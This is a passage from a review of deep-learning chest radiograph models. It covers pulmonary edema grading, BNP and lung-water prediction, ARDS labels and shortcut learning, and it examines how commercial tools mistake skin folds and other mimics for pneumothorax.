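| Another disease | 9 | 18 |
| Low lung volumes | 3 | 3 |
| Poor exposure | 3 | 7 |
| Patient position | 1 | 1 |
| External device | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 8 | 14 |
| **Total, of 141 images** | **63** | **81** |

More than half of the autoencoder network's errors were borderline cases where its grade was arguably reasonable. Patient position, the subject of Tang and colleagues' second example, explained only one error per network. But these reasons are judgments made after the fact, and Horng and colleagues did not set out to collect badly positioned images, so we can't tell from this count how often bad positioning causes errors. The "another disease" errors, which matter more for the question of cause, made up 14% of one network's errors and 22% of the other's,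 even though every patient had heart failure.

Horng and colleagues argue that their model "is not biased against detecting non-cardiogenic pulmonary edema", because they graded the edema separately from signs of heart failure such as a large heart. They found several images with a very large heart and effusions that the networks correctly graded as free of edema. But they never tested the networks on patients with leakage edema alone. And if patients with larger hearts tend to have worse edema, a network can still learn to use heart size even though the labels leave it out.

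Even a correct grade could mislead a doctor about the cause of the edema. The scale follows the course of cardiogenic edema, and Horng and colleagues list a typical wedge pressure for each step, rising to more than 25 mmHg for alveolar edema. Injured lungs can fill with fluid at normal pressure, so a patient with ARDS could correctly be graded 3 and have a wedge pressure of 10 mmHg.

### Blood markers and measured lung water

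Training a model to predict a laboratory measurement avoids the disagreements between radiologists. In *Deep Learning Radiographic Assessment of Pulmonary Edema from Serum Biomarkers*, Huynh (2022) trained networks at the University of California San Diego to predict BNP, or the related marker NT-proBNP, from a radiograph. The data were 27,748 images from 16,401 patients who had a blood test within 24 hours of the image.

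NT-proBNP ranged up to about 70,000 pg/ml, so a few extreme values could have dominated the training. Huynh therefore used the logarithm of each value:

penalty = |ln(1 + measured value) − ln(1 + predicted value)|

Predicting 2,000 when the true value is 1,000 costs about 0.69, and so does predicting 20,000 when it is 10,000.

With images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the AUROC was 0.90 for detecting a BNP above 100 and 0.86 for an NT-proBNP above 400. Huynh also asked five chest radiologists to grade 50 images each for edema. The AUROC against their labels was about 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 depending on the radiologist. Huynh thinks the radiologists had different thresholds for calling edema. Each also read different images, which could explain some of the spread.

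Huynh repeated the training with smaller images. At 64 by 64 pixels, septal lines and peribronchial cuffing are invisible, yet the AUROC for NT-proBNP was still 0.80, so most of the performance didn't depend on these fine signs of edema. To find out what the networks used, Huynh blurred the lungs in the test images. This lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 for networks trained on images of up to 256 by 256 pixels, and by 0.13 for the network trained on 1,024-pixel images.

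Huynh suggests that the low-resolution networks may have used body build or heart size. They may also have used large white areas in the lungs, which remain visible after blurring, so the test doesn't prove that they ignored the lungs. But heart size would be a natural feature for such a network to learn, because its target is a sign of heart strain.

Training a model to predict BNP gives it some information about the cause of edema, because heart failure raises BNP and leakage alone may not. But the link is weak, since sepsis can also raise BNP. Horng and colleagues add that BNP is a poor proxy for acute edema because a level of 1,000 may reflect a sudden worsening in one patient and be the usual level for another.

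Schulz, Rasch and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning model enables accurate prediction and quantification of pulmonary edema*, trained a network on chest radiographs from patients whose lung fluid had been measured by thermodilution. In this method, doctors inject cold fluid into a vein and track the temperature change in an artery to calculate an index of the water in the lungs outside the blood vessels. All the patients were in one intensive care unit in Munich. The team trained the network on 374 radiographs and tested it on 97 later ones from other patients. It distinguished an index of 15 or more from lower values with an AUROC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 93%.

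This is surprisingly good for so few training images, each shrunk to 300 by 300 pixels. Schulz and colleagues cite studies that found good, modest or poor correlation between radiologists' edema scores and measured lung water. Their network was more accurate at sorting patients into three groups (95%) than into two (93%), although three groups should be harder. With 97 test images, two percentage points is about two patients, so chance could explain the difference. Nobody has tested the network at another hospital or on images from standard upright machines.

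Even a perfect version of this network would not identify the cause of the edema, because lung water rises in both heart failure and ARDS. A patient with a lung water index of 20 could have either.

Wedge pressure is closer to the mechanism of cardiogenic edema. Saito, Omae and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative estimation of pulmonary artery wedge pressure from chest radiographs*, trained a network to predict it, with heart failure in mind. Such a network could in principle distinguish high-pressure edema from edema at normal pressure, but it would still have the weaknesses of wedge pressure as a reference standard.

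### ARDS labels made with the chart open

Sjoding and colleagues trained a network to detect ARDS, a label that does depend on the cause of the edema. They first trained it to recognize common findings in 595,506 public radiographs, then trained it on 8,072 images from 1,778 patients with acute respiratory failure at the University of Michigan. At least two physicians rated each of these images from 1 (confident it was not ARDS) to 8 (confident it was) while looking at the rest of the patient's record. The scale had no middle value, so they had to lean toward or against ARDS.

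The physicians could see from the chart that a patient had sepsis or a failing heart. The network received only the image and the rating, so it could learn any visible differences between ARDS and other cases but could not identify a cause that only the chart revealed.

On 1,560 new images from the same hospital, the network's AUROC was 0.92. At least six physicians had reviewed 413 of these images, and on that subset the network had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 88%, about as good as individual physicians. On 958 images of patients with sepsis at a hospital in Philadelphia, the AUROC was 0.88. It rose to 0.93 when Sjoding and colleagues left out the images that physicians had called equivocal because of other abnormalities or poor technique, but this made the task easier by removing many hard cases.

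Clear mistakes were rare. When all six physicians saw no ARDS, the network gave a probability above 50% for 6 of 155 images. When all six saw ARDS, it gave a probability below 50% for 2 of 27. Sjoding and colleagues examined examples of both kinds of error using heat maps, which highlight the areas that most influenced a score. In the missed cases, the heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. In the false alarms, they highlighted disease in the right lung only, though ARDS requires opacities in both. Sjoding and colleagues suggest that the network recognized the texture of injured lung without properly accounting for its location.

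None of their results isolates cardiogenic edema. They compared patients by age, sex, race and body mass index, but not by the cause of the respiratory failure. The 1,122 test images without ARDS could include one-sided pneumonia and fairly clear lungs as well as heart failure. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over these groups, so a good score can coexist with total failure on one of them. Suppose that 10% of the images without ARDS showed cardiogenic edema and the network could only guess on those, for an AUROC of 0.5. It would still reach 0.92 overall if it scored 0.967 on the rest:

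0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.967 = 0.92

The true figure for cardiogenic edema may be far better than 0.5, but the published results can't rule out this case.

Arora, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays*, trained a network to identify opacities in both lungs instead of ARDS, because ARDS is so complex to diagnose. A doctor who sees this result knows that the cause is still undetermined. Three physicians labeled 7,800 images of patients with sepsis, using "equivocal" for images that were unclear or that they could not interpret without knowing more about the patient. The network learned to use this label too, so that it could pass such images to a doctor. Its AUROC was 0.82 at the original hospital and 0.84 on images from MIMIC-CXR. These figures are lower than those of Sjoding and colleagues, but the tasks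 and patients differ.

### Age, sex and other substitutes for heart failure

A network can still learn the wrong thing from labels that depend on the cause of edema. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when heart failure is correlated with another patient attribute in the training data. They used data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a large hospital. At least two clinicians read each patient's chart and images and rated how likely heart failure and pneumonia were.

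They first trained networks to predict the attributes themselves. From the radiograph alone, a network could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.96, a body mass index of 30 or more with 0.91, and a pacemaker with 0.97. The AUROC for an age of 63 or over was 0.72, but networks trained on the much larger MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert collections reached 0.90 and 0.95 for similar cutoffs. It was harder to predict whether a patient was Black, with an AUROC of 0.66.

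Jabbour and colleagues then built deliberately skewed training sets. In one, sex matched the heart failure diagnosis perfectly, so a network could get every training case right by recognizing sex and ignoring the heart and lungs. They built similar sets for age, body mass index, race and pacemakers. For comparison, they trained networks on sets of similar size in which the attribute had no link to heart failure. They tested all the networks on the same 111 patients, among whom heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes.

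Skewing by sex lowered the AUROC for heart failure from 0.81 to 0.66. Skewing by body mass index or race also made a statistically significant difference. The drop for age was not significant (p = 0.20), and skewing by pacemaker caused no measurable drop (p = 0.70). Very few patients had pacemakers, and only about 5% of the pacemaker-skewed training set (some 40 people) had heart failure, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The race result is also uncertain, because its skewed training set contained only about seven patients with heart failure.

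The effect of sex also appeared in much larger datasets. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert have no label for heart failure, so Jabbour and colleagues used pneumonia instead. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one and from 0.82 to 0.63 in the other.

Patients of different ages or sexes may differ in other ways too, so Jabbour and colleagues also created an artificial attribute. They smoothed each image with one of two slightly different filters and matched the choice of filter to the diagnosis. When the filters were easiest to tell apart, a network trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.53 for heart failure, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.82 without the skew. The same problem could arise if two hospitals process their images differently and one treats more heart failure.

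Their fix limits what the network can learn from the skewed data. They first trained it on the 14 findings in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and then on pneumonia in their own patients, which they assumed was unrelated to the attribute. They then froze all the filters and used the skewed heart-failure data to train only the last layer, which has about a thousand weights. This let the network reweight its existing features but not learn new ones for recognizing sex or age.

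| Attribute matched to heart failure | Ordinary training | All layers, after public data | Last layer only, after public data | Last layer only, after public data and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

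The repair improved the score for every attribute, but not all of the gain came from removing a shortcut. The largest improvement was for pacemaker, even though skewing the data by pacemaker had done no measurable harm. Most of that improvement came from training on the public radiographs first, which probably helped because there were so few heart-failure cases to learn from. For age, most of the gain came from freezing the filters and adding the pneumonia step.

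The repair also left part of the shortcut in place. Jabbour and colleagues checked how well each network's heart-failure score predicted the patient's sex. The AUROC was 0.92 after ordinary training and 0.84 after the repair. The repaired network's score therefore predicted sex better than it predicted heart failure, for which its AUROC was 0.73. In the filter experiments, the repair lost most of its benefit when pneumonia itself was strongly linked to the filter.

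A perfect match between sex and diagnosis is far more extreme than any correlation likely to appear in hospital data, so the experiments show what a network can do with a shortcut, but not how much real edema models depend on one. Some correlations are also useful. Heart failure is more common in older people, and a network that uses age may do better wherever this holds.

### Has anyone tested the cause directly?

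No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how often a neural network names the right cause of edema on radiographs where doctors had established the cause independently. *Diagnostic Performance of the Radiographic Assessment of Lung Edema Score* (Zimatore, Jabaudon and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an edema score diagnoses ARDS, but people assign that score, not a neural network.

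The closest tests are older and address somewhat different questions. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks on data without a skew to identify heart failure among patients with respiratory failure, and the networks reached an AUROC of about 0.82. This suggests the images contain useful information about the cause. But the patients without heart failure included people with pneumonia or chronic lung disease, and many may not have had edema.

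Stubblefield, Hervert and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer learning with chest X-rays for ER patient classification*, came closer to the doctor's actual problem. They studied 171 emergency patients with acute breathlessness and labeled each one's illness as cardiac, infectious, both or neither. They ran the radiographs through CheXNet, a network that scores 14 common findings, and gave its scores to a second program that predicted the cause. The program's average accuracy was:

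| Information used | Cardiac or not | Infectious or not |
|---|---|---|
| Radiograph scores | 60% | 64% |
| Clinical data | 70% | 64% |
| Both | 75% | 68% |

For cardiac causes, the clinical data were more useful than the image, and BNP was the most useful of those data. The program treated edema, an enlarged heart and effusions as evidence for a cardiac cause and against an infectious one. That rule may have been sensible in this small group, but it would favor the wrong cause in a patient whose edema came from sepsis. The program also used CheXNet's pneumothorax score as a clue to heart disease, which Stubblefield and colleagues say makes no clinical sense.

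These results only weakly measure the failure that Tang and colleagues describe. With the radiograph alone, accuracy for cardiac causes ranged from 53% to 75% across the five parts of the data. A simpler statistical model did better with the same image scores, averaging 66%. The "infectious" category included pneumonia without any leakage edema, and the "cardiac" category included heart-rhythm problems that may not cause lung edema.

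*Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model* notes that pneumonia and edema are also hard to separate because both can produce similar infiltrates. In *AI model can differentiate pneumonia and pulmonary edema* (Morton, 2023), a San Diego radiologist says this overlap caused false alarms in two separate networks, one for pneumonia and one for NT-proBNP. Her group combined them into one and tested it on 249 images. Agreement with expert radiologists rose from 78% to 80% for pneumonia (about five images) and from 83% to 84% for edema (two or three images). Agreement with radiologists can't establish the cause either if the radiologists are unsure of it.

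The most familiar failure of edema models has hardly been measured. There is good reason to expect it in networks trained on labels that leave out the cause of the edema. For networks trained on a diagnosis, nobody has published a figure that would settle whether it occurs.

### One patient, several models

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman with a pacemaker develops ARDS from a kidney infection. She is lying flat on a ventilator and has received several liters of fluid. An echocardiogram shows that her heart pumps and fills normally. Her bedside radiograph shows white patches in both lungs, a heart that looks large and a wide vascular pedicle. Nobody has tested the models on this case, so the likely scores below are inferred from how each model was trained.

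A network trained on report labels would probably give high scores for edema, an enlarged heart and support devices. The edema label would be correct but wouldn't identify the cause. If a second program like Stubblefield and colleagues' used those scores to infer the cause, the scores for edema and an enlarged heart would both make it more likely to choose a cardiac one.

The severity network would probably assign grade 3. That grade may be right about the amount of fluid, but it would mislead a doctor who took it as a sign of high pressure. The lung-water network would probably also give a high value, which could mislead a doctor in the same way.

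The BNP network would probably predict a high level because her heart looks large, and perhaps because she has a pacemaker, since many people with pacemakers have heart disease. Her BNP might in fact be high, but because of the sepsis. The network could then predict the blood test correctly while a doctor who relied on it got the diagnosis wrong.

Sjoding and colleagues' network is the most likely to indicate ARDS, because physicians with access to charts labeled cases like hers as ARDS in its training data. But her pacemaker could lower her score if few of the ARDS patients in that data had one. Arora and colleagues' network would probably label the image as showing opacities in both lungs, or as equivocal.

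A heart-failure network trained on skewed data is the most likely to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its last layer starts at −2 and adds 1.5 for edema, 1 for a large heart, 1 for signs of old age in the bones and 1 for a pacemaker. The total is 2.5, or a probability of 92%. A 40-year-old with the same lungs and heart but no pacemaker would get 0.5, or 62%. The extra 30 percentage points come from the signs of age and the pacemaker.

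Her age and pacemaker are still evidence, because they make heart failure more likely before anyone looks at her lungs. But her doctor already knows about both and may count them twice. If the doctor takes 92% as a reading of the lungs alone and then adds the same 2 points for age and the pacemaker, the total rises to 4.5 and the probability to 99%.

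## Artifacts and other findings mistaken for disease

Tang and colleagues say a radiologist would also easily catch a false infiltrate caused by the patient's position. Researchers have hardly tested models on this mimic, but they know far more about another, the skin fold, which commercial software often reports as a pneumothorax.

### How a skin fold comes to look like a collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, the lung shrinks away from the ribs, leaving air on both sides of its thin outer lining. The lining appears as a fine white line where the X-ray beam runs along it. Outside that line the image is evenly dark, because the lung's blood vessels end at the lining.

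A skin fold forms when staff slide the detector behind a patient in bed and loose skin on the back bunches up against it. The extra tissue blocks more of the beam and leaves a paler band on the image. If soft tissue has an attenuation coefficient of about 0.2 per centimeter, a fold 1 cm thick removes another 18% of the beam (1 − e^(−0.2)). The band often fades gradually on one side and stops sharply on the other, and the sharp side can fall just where the edge of a collapsed lung would be.

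Radiologists can usually tell a skin fold from a collapsed lung. A fold makes an edge that is gray on one side and darker on the other, while the lining of a collapsed lung makes a thin line with dark on both sides. The lung's vessels continue past a fold, and the fold's edge may extend beyond the ribs. If doubt remains, staff can smooth out the skin and take another image.

Some of these differences are very small. A large detector is about 43 cm wide, so when software shrinks the image to 320 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.3 mm. At that scale, a thin line and an edge can look much the same. Commercial products may use higher-resolution images.

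The edges of monitoring patches, the sticky pads that pick up the heartbeat, can also cross the lung. A reader recognizes a patch by its regular shape and attached wire. RT Medical, a Brazilian medical imaging site, lists other mimics near the top of the lung, including the shadow alongside the first rib, the inner border of the shoulder blade, air under the skin, and bullae (large, thin-walled air pockets in damaged lung).

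The top of the lung is also where software detects a pneumothorax best on a supine image. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a Fujifilm product at the University of Tokyo Hospital, using CT to locate the air. The software found 70% of pneumothoraces in the upper lung and 38% in the lower lung. When a patient lies flat, air lower down gathers in front of the lung and makes no clear line at the side, but air at the top can still make one. That line is therefore the most useful cue on a supine image, but skin folds and ribs imitate it.

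### Healthy lungs that look white and scars that look new

A shallow breath leaves the diaphragm high and squeezes the lung's vessels and tissue into a smaller area of the image. If a lung is 25 cm tall after a deep breath and 20 cm tall after a shallow one, with the same width and the same amount of blood and tissue, the shallow breath puts 25% more blood and tissue behind each square centimeter of the image. The effect is strongest at the lung bases, where crowded vessels can look like pneumonia or edema. Readers check for a shallow breath by counting the ribs visible above the diaphragm, usually nine or ten at the back after a full breath.

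When the patient is rotated, more muscle or breast tissue lies in front of one lung than the other, so one side looks whiter. Rotation also moves the shadows of the heart and large vessels across the lung. Nakamura and colleagues detected rotation by comparing the bony bumps along the middle of the spine with the inner ends of the collarbones. On a straight image, the bumps lie between the two ends. The researchers counted the patient as rotated if a bump overlapped either end.

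When a patient lies flat, fluid can spread out behind the lung and make the whole lung look whiter on the X-ray. The lung's vessels often remain visible through the haze, which suggests that the fluid is outside the lung.

Old scarring causes a different kind of error, in which the model detects a real abnormality but gives the wrong diagnosis. Fibrosis, or scar tissue in the lung, tends to produce a network of lines, shrink the lung and pull nearby structures toward it. Airspace disease, in which fluid, pus or blood fills the alveoli, tends to produce softer, more even white areas, and it can appear within hours. The two can look alike on a single image, but an earlier radiograph often distinguishes them, because scars look the same from year to year. A model that receives only the current image can't make that comparison.

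### Four commercial tools in four Danish hospitals

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease, Pneumothorax, and Pleural Effusion*, tested four products on consecutive adults who had a chest radiograph in January 2020. There were 2,040 patients, with a median age of 72, and a third of them had at least one of the three findings. Two thoracic radiologists labeled each image, with a third if they disagreed. They could look at all the patient's earlier and later imaging, so they had a better chance than most readers of recognizing an old scar. The ranges below run from the lowest result to the highest:

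| | Airspace disease | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 393 | 78 | 365 |
| AUROC | 0.83–0.88 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 72–91% | 63–90% | 62–95% |
| Specificity, image normal or with one finding | 85–96% | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Specificity, image with four or more findings | 27–69% | 96–99% | 65–92% |

The last row is the most worrying for airspace disease. In the test, 421 patients had four or more findings on the image but no airspace disease. A tool with a specificity of 27% would wrongly report airspace disease in about 307 of them, and even one with 69% would do so in about 130. Among the 772 patients with at most one finding, a tool would wrongly report it in between 31 and 116.

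Other findings can be mistaken for airspace disease, since an effusion and a collapsed part of the lung both whiten the image. Patients with many findings are also more likely to be X-rayed in bed, usually with an AP projection, and all the tools had lower specificity for airspace disease on AP images than on PA ones. Plesner and colleagues analyzed the number of findings and the projection separately, so it's unclear from their results how much each contributed to the false positives.

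The tools also missed subtle disease. Their sensitivity was 33% to 61% for vague airspace disease and 9% to 94% for small pneumothoraces and effusions, compared with 81% to 100% for larger findings.

The radiology reports written during ordinary care had fewer false positives than the AI tools. According to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging, the false-positive rate for airspace disease was 11.6% for the reports and 13.7% to 36.9% for the tools. For effusion, it was 4.2% for the reports and 7.7% to 16.4% for three of the tools. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) states that when the tools reported a pneumothorax, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists. When they reported airspace disease, they were right 40% to 50% of the time.

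The 72 radiologists who wrote the reports could use the patient's history and earlier images. The comparison therefore reflects how the tools and radiologists perform in practice, but it doesn't show which would do better with the image alone.

In three of the published examples, every tool tested mistook a mimic for the finding it resembled. A 71-year-old man with worsening breathlessness had fibrosis in both lungs, which all four tools called airspace disease. A 78-year-old man had a skin fold on the right side of an AP image, which all four called a pneumothorax. A 72-year-old man had long-standing rounding of the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, which all four called an effusion. The original radiology reports were right in all three cases. Plesner and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur, but they show that a hospital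 can't count on a second product to catch the first one's mistake.

### What sets off false pneumothorax alarms

At a South Korean hospital, commercial software from Lunit analyzes every chest radiograph. Two radiologists reviewed the radiographs it flagged for pneumothorax between March and December 2021, leaving out children and repeat images from the same visit. Of the 331 alarms, 195 were false, giving a positive predictive value of 41%.

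The positive predictive value was 88% for PA images and 20% for AP images. The patients also differed, so this gap doesn't prove that the software reads AP images worse. Those with a real pneumothorax were 42 years old on average, and those with a false alarm were 71. If pneumothorax was less common among patients with AP images, the predictive value would be lower for them even at the same specificity.

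The radiologists looked at the false alarms again to find out what might have caused them. Nakamura and colleagues did the same in Tokyo, where the software wrongly reported a pneumothorax on 19 of 340 sides of the chest that had none on CT. All the Tokyo images were taken with the patient supine.

| Suspected cause | South Korean hospital | Tokyo hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Skin fold | 40 | 10 |
| Monitoring patch or other device | 11 | 2 |
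| Bullae | 6 | 4 |
| Rib | 4 | 0 |
| Air under the skin | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier chest surgery | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 134 | 0 |
| **Total** | **195** | **19** |

Skin folds were the most common known cause of false alarms in both hospitals, but more than two-thirds of the false alarms in South Korea had no obvious explanation. Tokyo had no unexplained cases, partly because of how Nakamura and colleagues defined a false alarm. The Fujifilm software highlights an area without naming the abnormality, and they counted a highlighted area as a false alarm only if two specialists judged that the software had misread a mimic of pneumothorax.

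In their official reports, the South Korean radiologists rejected all 195 false alarms but missed 13 of the 136 real pneumothoraces, some of them small or long-standing. These results give much stronger support than the edema studies to Tang and colleagues' view of what radiologists can catch, at least when the radiologists are fully trained and have the patient's other images.

Doctors with less information did worse. Three intensive care specialists in Tokyo, who had only the supine image, had a specificity of 91% without the software and 96% with it. The software's own specificity was 94%, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the specialists read a different mix of images.

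A team in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, built the test set for *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) with extra radiographs showing skin folds, because colleagues often asked for advice about them. The set contained 125 radiographs, 52 of them with a pneumothorax. The number with skin folds is unclear, since the article gives both 41 and 56. Lunit's software had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.908 for board-certified radiologists and 0.607 for radiographers in their first year of work.

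Without the software, junior readers had a false-positive rate of 5% on images with a skin fold and 3% on images without one. Senior readers had a rate of 1% on both. With the software, the junior readers' rate on images with skin folds fell to 2%. Skin folds had no statistically significant effect on the readers' accuracy.

The team takes this as a sign that good software resists such artifacts, and cites an earlier test by Hillis and colleagues in which the AUROC was 0.964 with skin folds and 0.982 without. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because the software scored a healthy patient above one with a pneumothorax in 3.6% of pairs with skin folds, twice the 1.8% without them.

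Lunit's software did well in Kaohsiung, although most of its alarms in South Korea were false. Both results are possible because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common the disease is, while AUROC does not. In Kaohsiung, 42% of the images showed a pneumothorax. In South Korea, the software raised an alarm on only about 0.5% of all radiographs, but actual cases were even rarer.

Performance also varies by product. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a comparison of nine pneumothorax tools on 394 radiographs. Accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% and sensitivity from 54.3% to 92.5%, and the lowest specificity was about 80%. Specificity varied more widely, from 58.9% to 98.4%, in a UK test of seven lung cancer tools covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

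Facts outside the image can also make a false alarm implausible. According to RT Medical, a 2026 case report by Cacciapuoti and colleagues in *Emergency Radiology* describes an 81-year-old man who had just received a pacemaker on his left side. Software marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. His doctors doubted it but ordered more imaging to be safe, and found no pneumothorax. Doctors usually thread a pacemaker's wires through a vein near the collarbone, and the needle can puncture the lung on that side, but this would not normally cause a pneumothorax on the other side.

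*Traumatic Right Atrium Perforation Causing a Pneumothorax and Pneumopericardium, Treated Conservatively* describes a 68-year-old man who developed a pneumothorax on the side opposite his pacemaker. RT Medical therefore goes too far in saying that the side of the operation "destroys the hypothesis". Such cases are rare but possible, so the doctors were right to doubt the alarm and to check it.

### Edema read as consolidation, and the missing tests of position

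Consolidation is a dense form of airspace disease, often caused by pneumonia. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested ten leading CheXpert-trained models on 420 radiographs from another institution. At the radiologists' specificity of 93.5%, the models found 44.3% of consolidations on average, and the radiologists found 45.6%.

Rajpurkar and colleagues then examined 73 images on which a model had been wrong about consolidation. With the help of heat maps, they sorted the errors into four classes. Some images fell into more than one class, so the counts add up to 81:

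| Error | Count | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, wrong area highlighted | 36 | Small or faint consolidation |
| Missed, right area highlighted but score too low | 29 | Consolidation overlapping severe edema or normal anatomy |
| False alarm from a mimic | 13 | Severe edema, fibrosis, scarring or another lung lesion |
| False alarm from something that looked nothing like consolidation | 3 | Border of the heart, chest wall |

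Mimics caused 13 of the 16 false alarms but only a sixth of all errors. Most of the other errors were misses, and severe edema also contributed to these by hiding real consolidation. Lowering the threshold would have turned some of the 29 consolidations that the model located but scored too low into correct detections, but it would also have turned more mimics into false alarms.

None of the 13 mimics was a healthy lung that looked white because of rotation or a shallow breath. Few studies have tested that failure directly. Horng and colleagues attributed a few errors to position or low lung volumes, but only after the fact. Plesner and colleagues found lower specificity on AP images, which is consistent with position causing false alarms, but patients who have AP images are also sicker. Nakamura and colleagues measured rotation and found that it was associated with missed pneumothoraces.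 The software detected 7 of 15 on rotated images and 69 of 99 on the rest.

A better test would use two radiographs of the same patient taken minutes apart, one straight and one rotated, or one after a deep breath and one after a shallow breath. The lungs would be the same in both, so a large change in the score for pneumonia or edema would have to be caused by how the image was taken. Khan and colleagues published one such pair as a teaching example. A few hundred pairs would show how often the error in Tang and colleagues' second example occurs.

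### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of patients have a pneumothorax and that a model has a sensitivity of 85%. Its specificity is 98% in most patients but only 80% in those with a skin fold. These are invented figures, and for 10,000 patients of each kind they give:

| | No skin fold | Skin fold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 200 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 170 | 170 |
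| False alarms | 196 | 1,960 |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 8% |

Skin folds raise the share of alarms that are false from slightly more than half to 11 of every 12. The share is high even without them because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1.

In a real hospital the two groups are mixed. If 5% of 10,000 patients have skin folds, the model raises 98 false alarms among them and 186 among the other patients. The patients with folds then account for about a third of the false alarms, but overall specificity drops only from 98% to 97.1%.

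Published results from hospitals where about 2% of patients had a pneumothorax are similar to the first column or worse. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a product on 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria who had also had a CT scan. For pneumothorax, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 98%, which implies that roughly half of the alarms were correct. Specificity for consolidation was only 82%, but about half of those alarms were also correct because 18% of the patients had a consolidation. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested another product, which had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% for pneumothorax. Only 23% of its pneumothorax alarms were correct, while 78% of the pneumothoraces that radiologists reported were correct.

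### Ways to reduce false alarms

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. At the South Korean hospital, it would have removed many errors, since the average score was 39 out of 100 for false alarms and 89 for correct ones. But it can greatly reduce sensitivity. When the evaluation of the AI-based application counted only alarms with the highest confidence score, specificity rose from 95% to 99% and sensitivity fell from 70% to 30%. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23% to 30%. A higher threshold also can't separate a skin fold from a pneumothorax if the model gives both a high score.

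Another approach is to check the image before the model analyzes it. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection and Management of Pneumothoraces in Patients With COVID-19* describes a GE HealthCare product, built into a portable X-ray machine, that runs three quality checks to make sure an image is suitable for its pneumothorax detector. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (AIX-COVNET Collaboration, 2025) describes a set of quality checks developed and tested with data from 39 centers in seven countries.

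A check can help if it prompts staff to straighten the patient or smooth the skin and take another image. If it only stops the model from reading bad images, the sickest patients may lose the benefit of the model. In Tokyo, 13% of the pneumothoraces were on rotated images, and the software found almost half of those. Rejecting every rotated image would have lost these correct detections. A check for rotation would also miss a skin fold on a straight image.

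Developers can also train the model on more examples of mimics. In ordinary training, a rare mimic has little influence. Suppose a training set of 100,000 images includes 500 skin folds without a pneumothorax, and the network scores each one 0.9. Under the penalty formula, each receives a penalty of 2.30, but together they add only 0.0115 to the average. Showing each of them ten times as often would raise their contribution to about 0.11, so training would push the network harder to distinguish folds from lung edges. The Kaohsiung team found its cases by searching radiology reports for the words "skin fold", which would also be an easy way to collect training examples.

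Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) used a related method in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on yes-or-no labels and on annotations drawn on the images to show where the relevant features were. They hypothesize that this could reduce the influence even of confounders nobody has identified.

Earlier images would help most with old scars and long-standing changes like the rounded angle in the Danish test. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America in 2023 that tools might become much more powerful if they combined the image with the patient's history and earlier scans, but that no such systems existed yet. RT Medical now considers it technically feasible for models to use the patient's chart alongside the image, and sees regulation and hospital software as the main obstacles.

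The pacemaker case shows how much the history could matter. A pneumothorax follows 1% to 2% of these operations. Assume the rate is 1.5% and that one in 20 of these pneumothoraces is on the side opposite the pacemaker. If a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% on each side, its alarms would be right about 38% of the time on the pacemaker's side but only about 3% of the time on the opposite side.

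The patient's history can also be misleading. The 78-year-old man whose skin fold all four tools mistook for a pneumothorax had his radiograph after doctors placed a catheter in a large vein, a procedure that can cause a pneumothorax. Giving a model this history would have supported the false diagnosis, and only the details of the image could have corrected it.

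## Shortcuts: chest drains, patient position and hospital

A skin fold can cause a false pneumothorax alarm because it resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. A network can also learn to report a pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest drain, because the two often appear together in hospital data, even though a drain looks nothing like a collapsed lung. It can learn to use the patient's position, or marks that differ between hospitals, in the same way.

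### Why training produces shortcuts

The training penalty depends only on the score and the label, so any cue that predicts the label will lower it. Suppose a training set has 400 images, half of them with a pneumothorax. Three-quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and so do a quarter of the others, since doctors also use drains to remove fluid. The table shows how often a program that only detected drains would be right on these images, and on two other sets without the same link between drains and pneumothorax:

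| | Training data | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
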